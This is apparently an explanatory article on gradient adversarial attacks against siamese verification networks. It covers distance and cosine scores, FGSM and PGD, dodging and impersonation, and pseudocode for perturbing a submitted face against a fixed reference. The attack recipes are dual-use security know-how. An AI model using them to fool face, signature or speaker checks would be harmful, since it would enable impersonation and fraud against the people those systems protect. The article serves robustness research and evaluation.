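# Gradient attacks on siamese networks: making adversarial pairs by perturbing one input or both

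## How siamese networks compare inputs and how gradient attacks work

A siamese network is a neural network that measures how alike two inputs are. It passes both through the same encoder, a stack of layers that turns an image, signature or sentence into a list of numbers, and then measures the distance between the two lists. The most familiar use is face verification. For example, a camera photographs a traveller, the system compares the photograph with the one on file, and a gate opens if the two are close enough. An adversarial attack changes one or both images slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the comparison gives the wrong result.

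The standard attacks were developed for classifiers, which assign an image one label from a fixed list. A siamese network has no such list, which is a large part of its appeal. A bank that trained a classifier to tell its customers' signatures apart would have to retrain it for every new customer. To avoid this, LeCun, Hadsell and Chopra (2006), in *Learning Similarity Metrics with Invariances*, proposed learning a distance between inputs. Once the distance works, a handful of samples from a new category is enough, because the system only has to compare new inputs with those samples.

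### From two inputs to a decision

Take two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The encoder $g$, with weights $W$, turns each into a vector, its embedding. Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Homoglyph Attacks with a Siamese Neural Network*, write the comparison as

$$d_W(x_1, x_2) = \lVert g_W(x_1) - g_W(x_2) \rVert_2 .$$

Here the score $d$ is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. A pair counts as a match if $d$ is below a threshold $\tau$ and as a non-match otherwise.

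The two networks usually shown in diagrams share every weight, so they are one function, $g$, applied twice. Identical images therefore always get identical embeddings, and swapping the two inputs leaves the distance unchanged. Shared weights do not guarantee that two similar images get nearby embeddings, although *One-Shot Learning*, an online introduction to the subject, says they do and credits the claim to a 2015 paper by Koch and colleagues. Sharing weights ensures that both branches treat the same image in the same way, but it doesn't limit how steeply $g$ changes between an image and its near neighbours, and adversarial attacks depend on that steepness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already pointed out that adversarial examples reveal a flaw in a popular practice in computer vision, using Euclidean distance between convolutional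 features to approximate how different two images look.

The other common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $z_1 = g(x_1)$ and $z_2 = g(x_2)$:

$$s = \frac{z_1^\top z_2}{\lVert z_1 \rVert_2 \, \lVert z_2 \rVert_2} .$$

Cosine similarity $s$ runs from −1 to 1, and a larger value means the inputs are more alike, so the test becomes $s > \tau$. It ignores the length of the embeddings. Some encoders, such as the face recognition system in *FaceNet* (2015), constrain every embedding to length 1. The two scores then determine each other through $d^2 = 2 - 2s$, so a cosine threshold of 0.5 is the same rule as a distance threshold of 1.

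A third design learns the comparison as well as the encoder. Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov used it in *Siamese Neural Networks for One-shot Image Recognition (2015)*. Their network takes the absolute difference of the two embeddings in each coordinate, weights the differences, adds them up and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_k \, \lvert z_{1,k} - z_{2,k} \rvert + b\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}} .$$

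Training sets the weights $a_k$ and the offset $b$, so some coordinates can affect the result more than others. With "match" as the positive class, $p$ estimates the probability that the pair matches, and 0.5 is the natural threshold. Because of the absolute value, swapping the inputs doesn't change the result.

### Signatures in 1993, and the two kinds of error

A group at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed the architecture in 1993 to check signatures written on a pen tablet. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) described each signature by eight features, such as pen speed and whether the pen touched the tablet, at 200 points in time. Two sub-networks with identical weights each processed one signature, and the cosine between their outputs was the score. The training target was a cosine of 1 for two real signatures by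 the same person and −0.9 or −1 when one was a forgery.

When the system checked a signature, only one of the two sub-networks ran. The group had already passed the signer's last six signatures through it and stored a summary of the results, which was limited to 80 bytes to fit on a credit card's magnetic strip. Many later systems also compute one side of the comparison in advance. Woodbridge and colleagues use a network to look for malicious programs and web domains with names that imitate well-known ones. They embed the well-known names once and keep the vectors in a searchable index. The system flags a new name, such as svch0st.exe with a zero in place of the letter o, when its embedding falls within a threshold distance of a stored one.

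A genuine pair consists of two inputs that should match, such as two signatures by one person. An impostor pair consists of two inputs that should not. If the system declares an impostor pair a match, the error is usually called a false acceptance, and if it declares a genuine pair a non-match, the error is called a false rejection (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*). Bromley and colleagues tested their best network on 532 genuine signatures and 424 forgeries from 43 people. They set the threshold to catch 80% of the forgeries, a false acceptance rate of 20%. At that setting the system rejected 24 of the genuine signatures, a false rejection rate of 4.5%. A stricter threshold would have caught more forgeries but also rejected more genuine signatures.

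Neither error rate therefore means much without the other. Kilany and Mahfouz list two common ways of reporting both. The first is to fix the false acceptance rate and report the share of genuine pairs that are accepted. The second is to move the threshold until the two error rates are equal and report that value, the equal error rate. The choice also matters for attacks because it determines the threshold, and a pair whose score is already near the threshold needs only a small change in score to cross it.

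Siamese networks are used for much more than comparing signatures. *Integrated Feature Selection for classification and Representation Learning with Group-Lasso Siamese Networks* (Pal and Singh, 2026) mentions deciding whether two photographs show the same person, spotting forgeries and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Face verification, which also compares embeddings, now unlocks phones, authorises payments and supports border control. For untampered photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of faces in uncontrolled settings, Kilany and Mahfouz give an accuracy of 97.35% for the early deep network DeepFace and 99.83% for the later ArcFace.

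### Training the encoder

The encoder has to place genuine pairs close together and impostor pairs far apart. The standard way to get there is the contrastive loss, and Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, give its usual form. Let $D$ be the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, and let $Y$ be 0 for a genuine pair and 1 for an impostor pair. Then

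$$L = (1 - Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2} D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2} \big(\max\{0,\; m - D\}\big)^2 .$$

For a genuine pair, only the first term remains, so the loss is positive at any distance above zero. The second term, which contains a margin $m$, is the only one that applies to an impostor pair. With $m = 1$, an impostor pair at distance 0.4 has a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6)^2 = 0.18$, while one at distance 1.2 has zero loss and zero gradient, so it doesn't contribute to the weight updates during training.

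The loss needs the second term because, with only genuine pairs, a useless encoder that gave every image the same embedding would reach zero loss. Hadsell and colleagues compare the arrangement to points joined by springs. The springs between genuine pairs always pull, while those between impostor pairs push only when the two points are closer than $m$.

The margin and the threshold need not be equal. The margin shapes the encoder during training, and the designer picks the threshold afterwards from the error rates. The loss formula also varies between papers. Woodbridge and colleagues leave out the factors of one half, which changes little. Pal and Singh use $\max\{0, m - D^2\}$ without the outer square, so their margin applies to the squared distance and the gradient behaves differently near the margin. An attacker who tries to increase a training loss has to check which version it is.

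The triplet loss, which *FaceNet* uses, takes three images: an anchor, another photograph of the same person, and a photograph of somebody else. The loss is zero once the squared distance from the anchor to the photograph of somebody else exceeds the squared distance from the anchor to the other photograph of the same person by a set margin.

### Gradient attacks on a classifier with one input

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the output for image $x$ disagrees with the correct label $y$. Backpropagation supplies the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move. A gradient attack reuses this machinery. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels of $x$, and changes the pixels so that the loss goes up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017),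 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The formula contains one image and one class label, so it must change to fit a pair.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every perturbation whose size, in some chosen norm, is at most the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels if that does more damage. The two budgets are not interchangeable, because a perturbation that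 moves all $n$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ has an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which is 8.4 for a digit image of 784 pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

Comparing budgets also requires a common pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon = 8$ for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs with values from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR10 budget is about 0.03, a tenth of the MNIST budget. They also note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on this scale can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can be robust to a budget that large.

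**The fast gradient sign method.** Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack, FGSM, which takes one step:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big) .$$

Each pixel moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. A linear model, which multiplies the input by a weight vector $w$, is the easiest place to see why such a small change can have a large effect. Adding $\varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)$ to the input raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight (not the margin here). With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the output shifts by 0.1 in a model with 100 inputs and by 10 in a model with 10,000, though no single input changes by more than 0.01 in either. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its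 contributions mostly cancel.

For logistic regression, which is linear up to its last step, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The method also worked on deep networks, which are only roughly linear. At the same budget, a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

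An $\ell_2$ version replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its own length, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) records:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_2} .$$

The same survey cites an error rate of about 63 to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32. Making the step sixteen times larger barely changed the error rate, probably because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image and a long step goes beyond that region.

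**Projected gradient descent.** PGD deals with this by taking many short steps and computing a new gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x + \mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big) .$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. If a step leaves the budget, the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back, either by clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value (for an $\ell_\infty$ budget) or by shrinking the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ (for an $\ell_2$ budget). The method is called descent, although it raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from several such points, keeping the best result. They used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 or 20 steps of 2 on CIFAR10.

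They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were nearly equal. From these experiments on two small image collections, they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, which they called a "universal" first-order adversary. The word has caused some confusion, since "universal" more often describes one perturbation that works on many images. A table in Kilany and Mahfouz's survey puts FGSM and PGD under that heading, but both compute a separate perturbation for every image.

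### White-box and transfer attacks

FGSM and PGD use the network's gradient, so an attacker needs the architecture and weights to compute it. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. Without it, an attacker can train or download a similar network, attack that one, and try the result on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it is the most common kind of black-box attack. It often works because networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same altered images.

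The results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR10 show how much the difference matters. They trained a network on PGD examples to make it resistant to attack, then attacked it with gradients from three sources: the network itself, a second network trained in the same way from a different random start, and a copy trained only on ordinary images. The table gives the share of images that the target still classified correctly at $\varepsilon = 8$. Without any attack, it classified 87.3% correctly.

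| Attack | Gradients from the target itself | From a second resistant network | From an ordinary copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | not reported | not reported |

These accuracies date from 2017 and are of historical interest, but the spread between them is still instructive. A white-box attacker with 20 steps could cut this network's accuracy almost in half, yet someone who tested it only with perturbations from an ordinary copy would have concluded that attacks lower its accuracy by about one percentage point.

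## Why a one-input attack cannot be used unchanged

FGSM and PGD need a class label, but the only label a pair of images has is whether it should match. Even Kilany and Mahfouz's survey about face verification defines an adversarial example by $f(x) = y$ and $f(x^{\text{adv}}) \neq y$, which doesn't include the second photograph. Anyone who attacks a pair therefore has to rewrite the attack. Some mistakes in the rewriting produce an attack that changes no pixels, which makes the network look robust without testing it.

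### The right direction depends on the pair

Against a classifier, the attacker always pushes the loss up. With a distance score, the attacker has to push a genuine pair apart but pull an impostor pair together. Let $t = 1$ for a genuine pair and $t = -1$ for an impostor pair. If the attacker changes only $x_1$, the objective is

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; t \, d_W(x_1 + \delta, x_2),$$

and FGSM becomes

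$$x_1^{\text{adv}} = x_1 + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(t \,\nabla_{x_1} d_W(x_1, x_2)\big).$$

For cosine similarity, where a larger value means the inputs are more alike, $-t\,s$ replaces $t\,d$. Without the minus sign, every step makes genuine pairs more alike and impostor pairs less alike, so accuracy rises under attack.

*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019), which deals with finding the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras, uses a separate formula for each case. One adds the signed gradient of the distance and the other subtracts it. *Siamese networks for generating adversarial examples* (Kulkarni, 2018) covers both cases with one formula, which multiplies the gradient of the output $p$ by $\operatorname{sign}(0.5 - \hat{y})$. Here $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the network currently classifies the pair as a match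 and 0 if it doesn't, so each step goes against the current decision. Kulkarni's algorithm first checks that this decision is correct, since otherwise the attack would correct some of the network's mistakes.

In face verification, an attack on a genuine pair is called a dodging attack, and an attack on an impostor pair is called an impersonation attack. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) uses these terms for its tests on 500 pairs of faces. A classifier gives each photograph one label, so a photograph of Alice labelled "Bob" is no longer labelled "Alice". A verification system compares the photograph with Alice and with Bob separately, so the photograph can match both. For example, suppose the threshold is 1 and the embeddings of Alice and Bob are 1.5 apart. An altered photograph of Alice can have an embedding 0.9 from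 each of them, which is close enough to match both.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested altered faces on a network whose gradients they had not used. Most of the faces that successfully impersonated the victim still matched the attacker. Combining the two objectives, matching the victim and not matching the attacker, in a weighted sum gave poor results, because a change that helps with one tends to hurt the other.

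Many encoders are trained as classifiers, so the old attack can still be run against their training classes, but Bai and colleagues found this much less effective than attacking the distance between embeddings. They trained an encoder to classify 750 pedestrians from Market-1501, a standard collection of street photographs. They then tested it on 751 other people, for whom none of the training labels is correct, by ranking photographs by their distance from a query. The encoder's mean average precision, which is 100 when every photograph of the right person ranks ahead of everyone else's, was 77.52 without an attack. An iterated version of FGSM lowered it to 52.93 when it attacked the classification loss and to 0.367 when it attacked the distance.

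An attack can change a photograph's class without stopping it from matching another photograph of the same person. In a one-dimensional embedding, for example, the boundary between two classes might be at 0.50, the two photographs at 0.40 and 0.45, and the match threshold at a distance of 0.30. Moving the second photograph to 0.55 changes its class, but the two are still only 0.15 apart, so they match.

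### Losses with no gradient

The contrastive loss has the right sign for both kinds of pair, but gradient attacks that try to raise it fail on impostor pairs whose distance $D$ exceeds the margin $m$. Such a pair, for example one with $D = 1.2$ and $m = 1$, has zero loss and zero gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image, and so does PGD when it starts from that image. A random start rarely helps, because random noise changes the distance only slightly and a pair well past the margin stays past it.

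These are the impostor pairs that the encoder separates best. A test that attacks the training loss would count all of them as defended.

The gradient of the distance itself doesn't have this problem. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{x_1} d = J(x_1)^\top \, \frac{z_1 - z_2}{d},$$

where $J(x_1)$ is the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of the embedding changes with each pixel, evaluated at $x_1$. The fraction is a vector of length 1 that points from $z_2$ to $z_1$. The margin doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so the gradient is as useful at a distance of 1.2 as at 0.8.

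The attacker loses nothing by replacing the contrastive loss with the distance $D$. Inside the margin, the gradient of the loss for an impostor pair is $-(m - D)\nabla D$, where $m - D$ is positive. For a genuine pair it is $D \nabla D$. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the positive factors have no effect and it takes the same step on the loss as it would on $-D$ for an impostor pair or $D$ for a genuine pair. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, omit the maximum with zero from the contrastive loss, so the gradient in their attack formula is the gradient of the distance with a plus or minus sign.

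The triplet loss is also flat once the photograph of somebody else is far enough away. Bai and colleagues discard the training loss for every network they attack, chiefly because pushing an image across a class boundary doesn't necessarily change its distance to other images. They add that attacking the training output directly is impractical for networks trained on pairs or triplets, because sampling is difficult and the attack takes too much computation. The distance attack lowered the mean average precision of one of their networks, trained with a triplet loss, from 67.86 to 0.211. This shows that the distance gradient works on such a network, but not how much worse an attack on the triplet loss would have done.

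**Saturated sigmoids.** Networks that learn the comparison, such as the one by Koch and colleagues, end in $p = \sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the weighted sum of the differences between the embeddings plus an offset. The gradient of the output is

$$\nabla_{x_1} p = p(1 - p)\, \nabla_{x_1} u .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $u = 0$, about 0.000045 at $u = 10$ and about 0.000000002 at $u = 20$. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic its small size wouldn't matter. But computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, and at that precision the value of $p$ at $u = 20$ rounds to exactly 1. This makes $1 - p$ exactly zero, and so the whole gradient is zero. At $u = -20$, the tiny value of $p$ can still be stored, so the sign survives. The first pairs to become impossible to attack are therefore those the network classifies as matches with the highest confidence.

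An attack that uses the size of the gradient weakens much earlier. Kulkarni's attack multiplies the raw gradient of $p$ by a fixed step size and stops after 100 steps. For the same $\nabla u$, a step at $u = 10$ is about 5,500 times smaller than a step at $u = 0$. Replacing $p$ with the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't fix this. For a genuine pair, the loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-(1 - p)$, which also rounds to zero.

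The remedy is to attack $u$ directly. Because the sigmoid always increases, $p > 0.5$ exactly when $u > 0$, so pushing $u$ across zero changes the decision. The objective becomes $-t\,u$, whose gradient has no factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

### Starting from two identical images

The distance from an image to itself is zero, the smallest value a distance can have. The squared distance is smooth at that point, so its gradient $2J(x_1)^\top(z_1 - z_2)$ is zero. Cosine similarity is at its maximum and has zero gradient for the same reason. The unsquared distance has a sharp corner there, like the absolute value at zero, and the formula for its gradient gives zero divided by zero. Depending on how the software computes the norm, the result is either zero or NaN, which makes any pixel it is added to invalid.

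This comes up in practice when the attacker has only one photograph. *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020) introduces the Self Metric Attack for this case. The attack adds random noise of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel, then uses PGD to push the noisy copy away from the original in the embedding space. On Market-1501, with $\varepsilon = 5$ on the 0-to-255 scale, it lowered a network's mean average precision from 76.02 to 2.34. An attack that pushed each image away from a different photograph of the same person lowered it to 3.20, so the lack of a second photograph did not weaken the attack here.

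Noise is enough because repeated gradient steps turn arbitrary noise into a direction in which the embedding moves quickly, at least while the following approximation holds. If $x_1 = x_2 + \eta$ for small noise $\eta$, then $z_1 - z_2$ is approximately $J\eta$, and the gradient of the squared distance is approximately $2J^\top J \eta$. Multiplying by $J^\top J$ strengthens the parts of the noise that change the embedding most and weakens the rest.

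The first step still depends on the noise. *FaceQAN* (Babnik, Peer and Štruc, 2022) reduces this dependence by starting from several noisy copies of a face. It uses the attack to measure image quality, on the theory that a good photograph's embedding is hard to move, and compares each attacked copy with the original by cosine similarity. A researcher testing a defence can also use several starts, but should keep the most damaging result for each pair, since a failed attack from one start doesn't show that the pair is safe.

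### One encoder, two gradients

Both branches of a siamese network use the same weights, which makes it easy to assume that they also have the same gradients. The gradient for the second image is

$$\nabla_{x_2} d = -J(x_2)^\top \, \frac{z_1 - z_2}{d} .$$

The gradient formula for $x_2$ differs from the one for $x_1$ only in having a minus sign and evaluating $J$ at $x_2$. For a linear encoder, $J$ is the same everywhere, so the two gradients are exact opposites. A deep encoder is nonlinear, and its $J$ changes from image to image.

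An encoder that squares a single number, $g(x) = x^2$, maps $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ to the embeddings 1 and 9, which are a distance of 8 apart. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the distance to 8.19, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises it to 8.61. A change of the same size therefore increases the distance about three times as much when the attacker applies it to the second input, even though swapping the two inputs would leave the distance at 8.

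The attacker has to compute the gradient for whichever image will change, and can't reuse one image's gradient for the other. If the two images start out identical and the program passes the same variable to both branches, every change moves both embeddings together and the distance stays at zero. The program instead has to hold the original's embedding constant and change only the copy, as the Self Metric Attack does.

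### A perturbation depends on its partner

The gradient for $x_1$ depends on $x_2$ through $z_1 - z_2$, so replacing $x_2$ with another photograph of the same person changes the direction in which the attack moves $x_1$. An attacker who doesn't know which photograph is on file needs a perturbation that also works against other photographs of that person.

Bouniot and colleagues use the triangle inequality to argue that dodging should often carry over. If $x_3$ is another photograph of the person in $x_2$, then

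$$d(x_1^{\text{adv}}, x_3) \;\geq\; d(x_1^{\text{adv}}, x_2) - d(x_2, x_3) .$$

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the attack pushes $x_1$ to a distance of 1.4 from $x_2$. If $x_3$ lies 0.3 from $x_2$, the altered image is at least 1.1 from $x_3$ and fails to match it too. If $x_3$ lies 0.6 from $x_2$, the altered image is only guaranteed to be at least 0.8 from $x_3$, so the pair may still match. For impersonation, the bound is a maximum instead of a minimum. An altered image 0.7 from one photograph of the victim can be up to 1.3 from another that lies 0.6 from the first, so it may fail to match the second photograph.

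The dodging results mostly favour the attacker. In one experiment by Bouniot and colleagues, each attack used one other photograph of the same person, taken from the query set, while the test ranked a separate gallery. Mean average precision still fell from 76.02 to 3.20, even though the attack had never used the gallery photographs. They write that the direction of a perturbation depends heavily on the one photograph chosen. Using several was more effective, but this advantage faded at budgets of 8 and above. These results measure ranking, however, and a photograph can drop far down a list without its distance crossing a verification system's threshold.

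*Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) reports an impersonation test in which attackers designed a pattern of light from one photograph of the actor Rowan Atkinson, projected it onto their own faces, and tried to match a different photograph of him. The attack succeeded for 23 of 25 people against FaceNet and for 21 of 25 against SphereFace, another face recognition network. Projected light isn't limited to small pixel changes, so these rates may not carry over to faint perturbations. Without a comparison against the photograph used to design the pattern, they also don't show how much switching photographs reduced the success rate.

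*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) has a better design for measuring this. It takes photographs of 142 people, altered to protect them from recognition, and compares each one first with the original and then with one to nine other photographs of the same person. In the second test, the protection counts as successful only if none of the other photographs matches. Because more comparisons give more chances of a false match, the study sets a separate threshold for each number of photographs, using 500 other people.

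*Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) measured how often a single perturbation worked on several photographs of the attacker. The success rate fell from 39.9% for one photograph to 2.28% for two and 0.6% for three. These results show that the attack depends strongly on the image that carries the perturbation, but they give little evidence about how much it depends on the photograph the system compares that image with.

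An attacker can also include several partners in the objective. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) defines the goal with two sets of faces, one that the altered image should match and one that it should not. For distance scores, a natural objective is

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \sum_{x' \in \text{Dodge}} d(x_1 + \delta, x') \;-\; \sum_{x' \in \text{Match}} d(x_1 + \delta, x') .$$

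The strongest attack by Bouniot and colleagues pushes an image away from other photographs of the same person and pulls it towards the person whose photographs are furthest away on average. It lowered the mean average precision in the same experiment to 0.53. The improvement over 3.20 doesn't come from the extra partners alone, because this attack pulls as well as pushes.

### Joining the pair into one tensor

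A programmer might object that most of this is unnecessary. A tensor is just an array of numbers, so one can stack the two images into a single array, treat "match" and "non-match" as two classes, and give the result to a standard attack library:

```
function pair_model(x):              # x[0] and x[1] hold the two images
    d = norm(g(x[0]) - g(x[1]))
    return [tau - d, d - tau]        # outputs for "match", "non-match"
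```

label = 0 if the pair is genuine, else 1
x_adv = PGD(pair_model, stack(x1, x2), label, epsilon)
```

This runs, and it changes the distance in the right direction. The library lowers the output for the correct class relative to the other, which raises the distance for a genuine pair and lowers it for an impostor pair. Researchers also combine libraries with attacks on pairs. For example, *adv reid*, the code for the experiments by Bouniot and colleagues, requires the attack library advertorch, although its documentation states that classification attacks don't apply to re-identification.

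The programmer still chooses the objective by choosing what `pair_model` returns. Most libraries apply a cross-entropy loss to the outputs, which here makes the probability of a non-match $\sigma(2(d - \tau))$. With embeddings of length 1, the distance is at most 2 and the sigmoid can't saturate. With longer embeddings, the distance can be in the tens, so the gradient can vanish again. Two identical images still give no usable gradient unless the library adds noise first, which plain FGSM doesn't do.

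The library also applies one budget to the whole array. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, each image can be perturbed by up to $\varepsilon$, but the two images share an $\ell_2$ budget.

Most importantly, the library by default changes every number in the array and so perturbs both images, which many attackers can't do. Speaker verification compares a new recording with one that the speaker enrolled earlier, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) notes that attackers usually have no access to the enrolled recording and can alter only the new one. Similarly, a traveller at a passport gate usually can't alter the photograph on file. To model such an attacker, the programmer has to move $x_2$ inside `pair_model` as a constant, so that the library receives only $x_1$.

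## Perturbing one input of the pair

Most verification systems compare a new input with a stored reference, and the attacker supplies only the new input. A forger writes the signature on a cheque but can't change the specimen at the bank. A phisher controls the phishing page but not the stored copy of the real login page that a detector compares it with. A one-input attack models these cases. The attacker may change the submitted input $x_1$ within the budget, while the stored reference $x_2$ stays fixed.

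*A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity* (Rodriguez Chivata, Ghiani and colleagues, 2026) justifies this one-input model on the grounds that the authority issuing an identity document enrols the reference image inside its own systems, while the new photograph passes through channels the authority doesn't control. *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with more access, who alters both images to attack a system that checks whether two ballot marks come from the same hand.

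The attacker also needs to submit the perturbed image digitally. Someone who uploads a photograph to an online identity check can set every pixel value, but a traveller in front of a gate's own camera would have to change something in the scene instead, as in the light projection attack.

A white-box attacker needs the encoder's weights and the embedding of the reference. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that designers usually keep their weights private, so white-box results describe a worst case. That case is still plausible, since the encoder in the main experiment below is free to download.

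### The gradient for the input that changes

Write $r = g(x_2)$ for the embedding of the reference and $z = g(x_1)$ for the embedding of the submitted input. Only $z$ depends on the pixels the attacker can change, so $r$ is a constant. In this notation, the gradient of the distance from the previous section is

$$\nabla_{x_1} d = J(x_1)^\top \, \frac{z - r}{d} .$$

Differentiating $d = \sqrt{\sum_k (z_k - r_k)^2}$ with respect to each coordinate of $z$ gives the fraction, and multiplying by $J(x_1)^\top$ converts it into the rate of change of $d$ with respect to each pixel. The attacker never has to write out $J$, which would have about 39 million entries for a colour image of 160 by 160 pixels and an embedding of 512 numbers. Backpropagation starts from the vector $(z - r)/d$ and computes the product in a single backward pass.

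For cosine similarity, let $\hat z$ and $\hat r$ be the two embeddings scaled to length 1, so that $s = z^\top \hat r / \lVert z \rVert_2$. The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_z s = \frac{\hat r}{\lVert z \rVert_2} - \frac{(z^\top \hat r)\, z}{\lVert z \rVert_2^3} = \frac{\hat r - s\,\hat z}{\lVert z \rVert_2}, \qquad \nabla_{x_1} s = J(x_1)^\top \, \frac{\hat r - s\,\hat z}{\lVert z \rVert_2} .$$

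The vector $\hat r - s\,\hat z$ is the component of the reference direction $\hat r$ perpendicular to $\hat z$. For example, if $\hat z = (1, 0)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $s = 0.6$ and the vector is $(0, 0.8)$. Stretching $z$ does not change the similarity, so the gradient has no component along $z$ and points only in the direction that turns $z$ towards $\hat r$.

If the encoder scales its embeddings to length 1, an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient takes the same step whether it raises the distance $d$ or lowers the similarity $s$. This is because $d^2 = 2 - 2s$, so $\nabla d = -\nabla s / d$, and the two gradients point in opposite directions.

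The gradient also gives a rough estimate of the budget an attack needs. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the largest change in $s$ that a linear approximation allows is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. A pair therefore changes sides at about

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\lvert s - \tau \rvert}{\lVert \nabla_{x_1} s \rVert_1} .$$

A pair is harder to attack when its score is far from the threshold, and when the encoder responds weakly to small changes in the image being perturbed.

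### The attack, line by line

With these gradients, PGD on one input is a short program. It uses cosine similarity and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, with `lo` and `hi` as the smallest and largest valid pixel values.

```
r = g(x2)                                     # embed the reference once
t = 1 if the pair is genuine, else -1
x = clip(x1 + noise(-eps, eps), lo, hi)       # random start

repeat K times:
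    s = cosine(g(x), r)
    G = gradient of (-t * s) with respect to x
    x = x + alpha * sign(G)                   # step
    x = clip(x, x1 - eps, x1 + eps)           # project onto the budget
    x = clip(x, lo, hi)                       # keep the pixels valid
    match = cosine(g(x), r) > tau             # check the threshold
    if match != (t == 1): return x

report failure
```

The reference input $x_2$ never changes, so the attacker can encode it once and reuse the embedding at every later step. An attacker who steals a database of stored embeddings can run the loop without seeing a reference photograph.

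**Starting at random.** The noise moves the search off points where the gradient vanishes.

**Stepping and projecting.** The projection limits the total change from the original $x_1$. Measuring from the previous step instead is an easy mistake, and it would let the perturbation grow without limit.

The last correction clips any pixel value outside the valid range, such as one brighter than white, to the nearest valid value. This can't break the budget, because the original values are all within the range and clipping only moves the perturbed values closer to them.

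The loop stops as soon as the decision changes, which saves time but leaves the score only just past the threshold. Rounding or compressing the image could then move it back. To measure success rates at several thresholds, it is better to run all $K$ steps and keep the most extreme score.

Panum and colleagues used a loop of this kind on encoders for images of birds, cars and products. They perturbed only one input to save computation, not because of which inputs an attacker might control. After ordinary training, the nearest reference image belonged to the right class at least 59.1% of the time on all three collections, and PGD reduced this to 4.0% or less.

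### Four hundred pairs of faces

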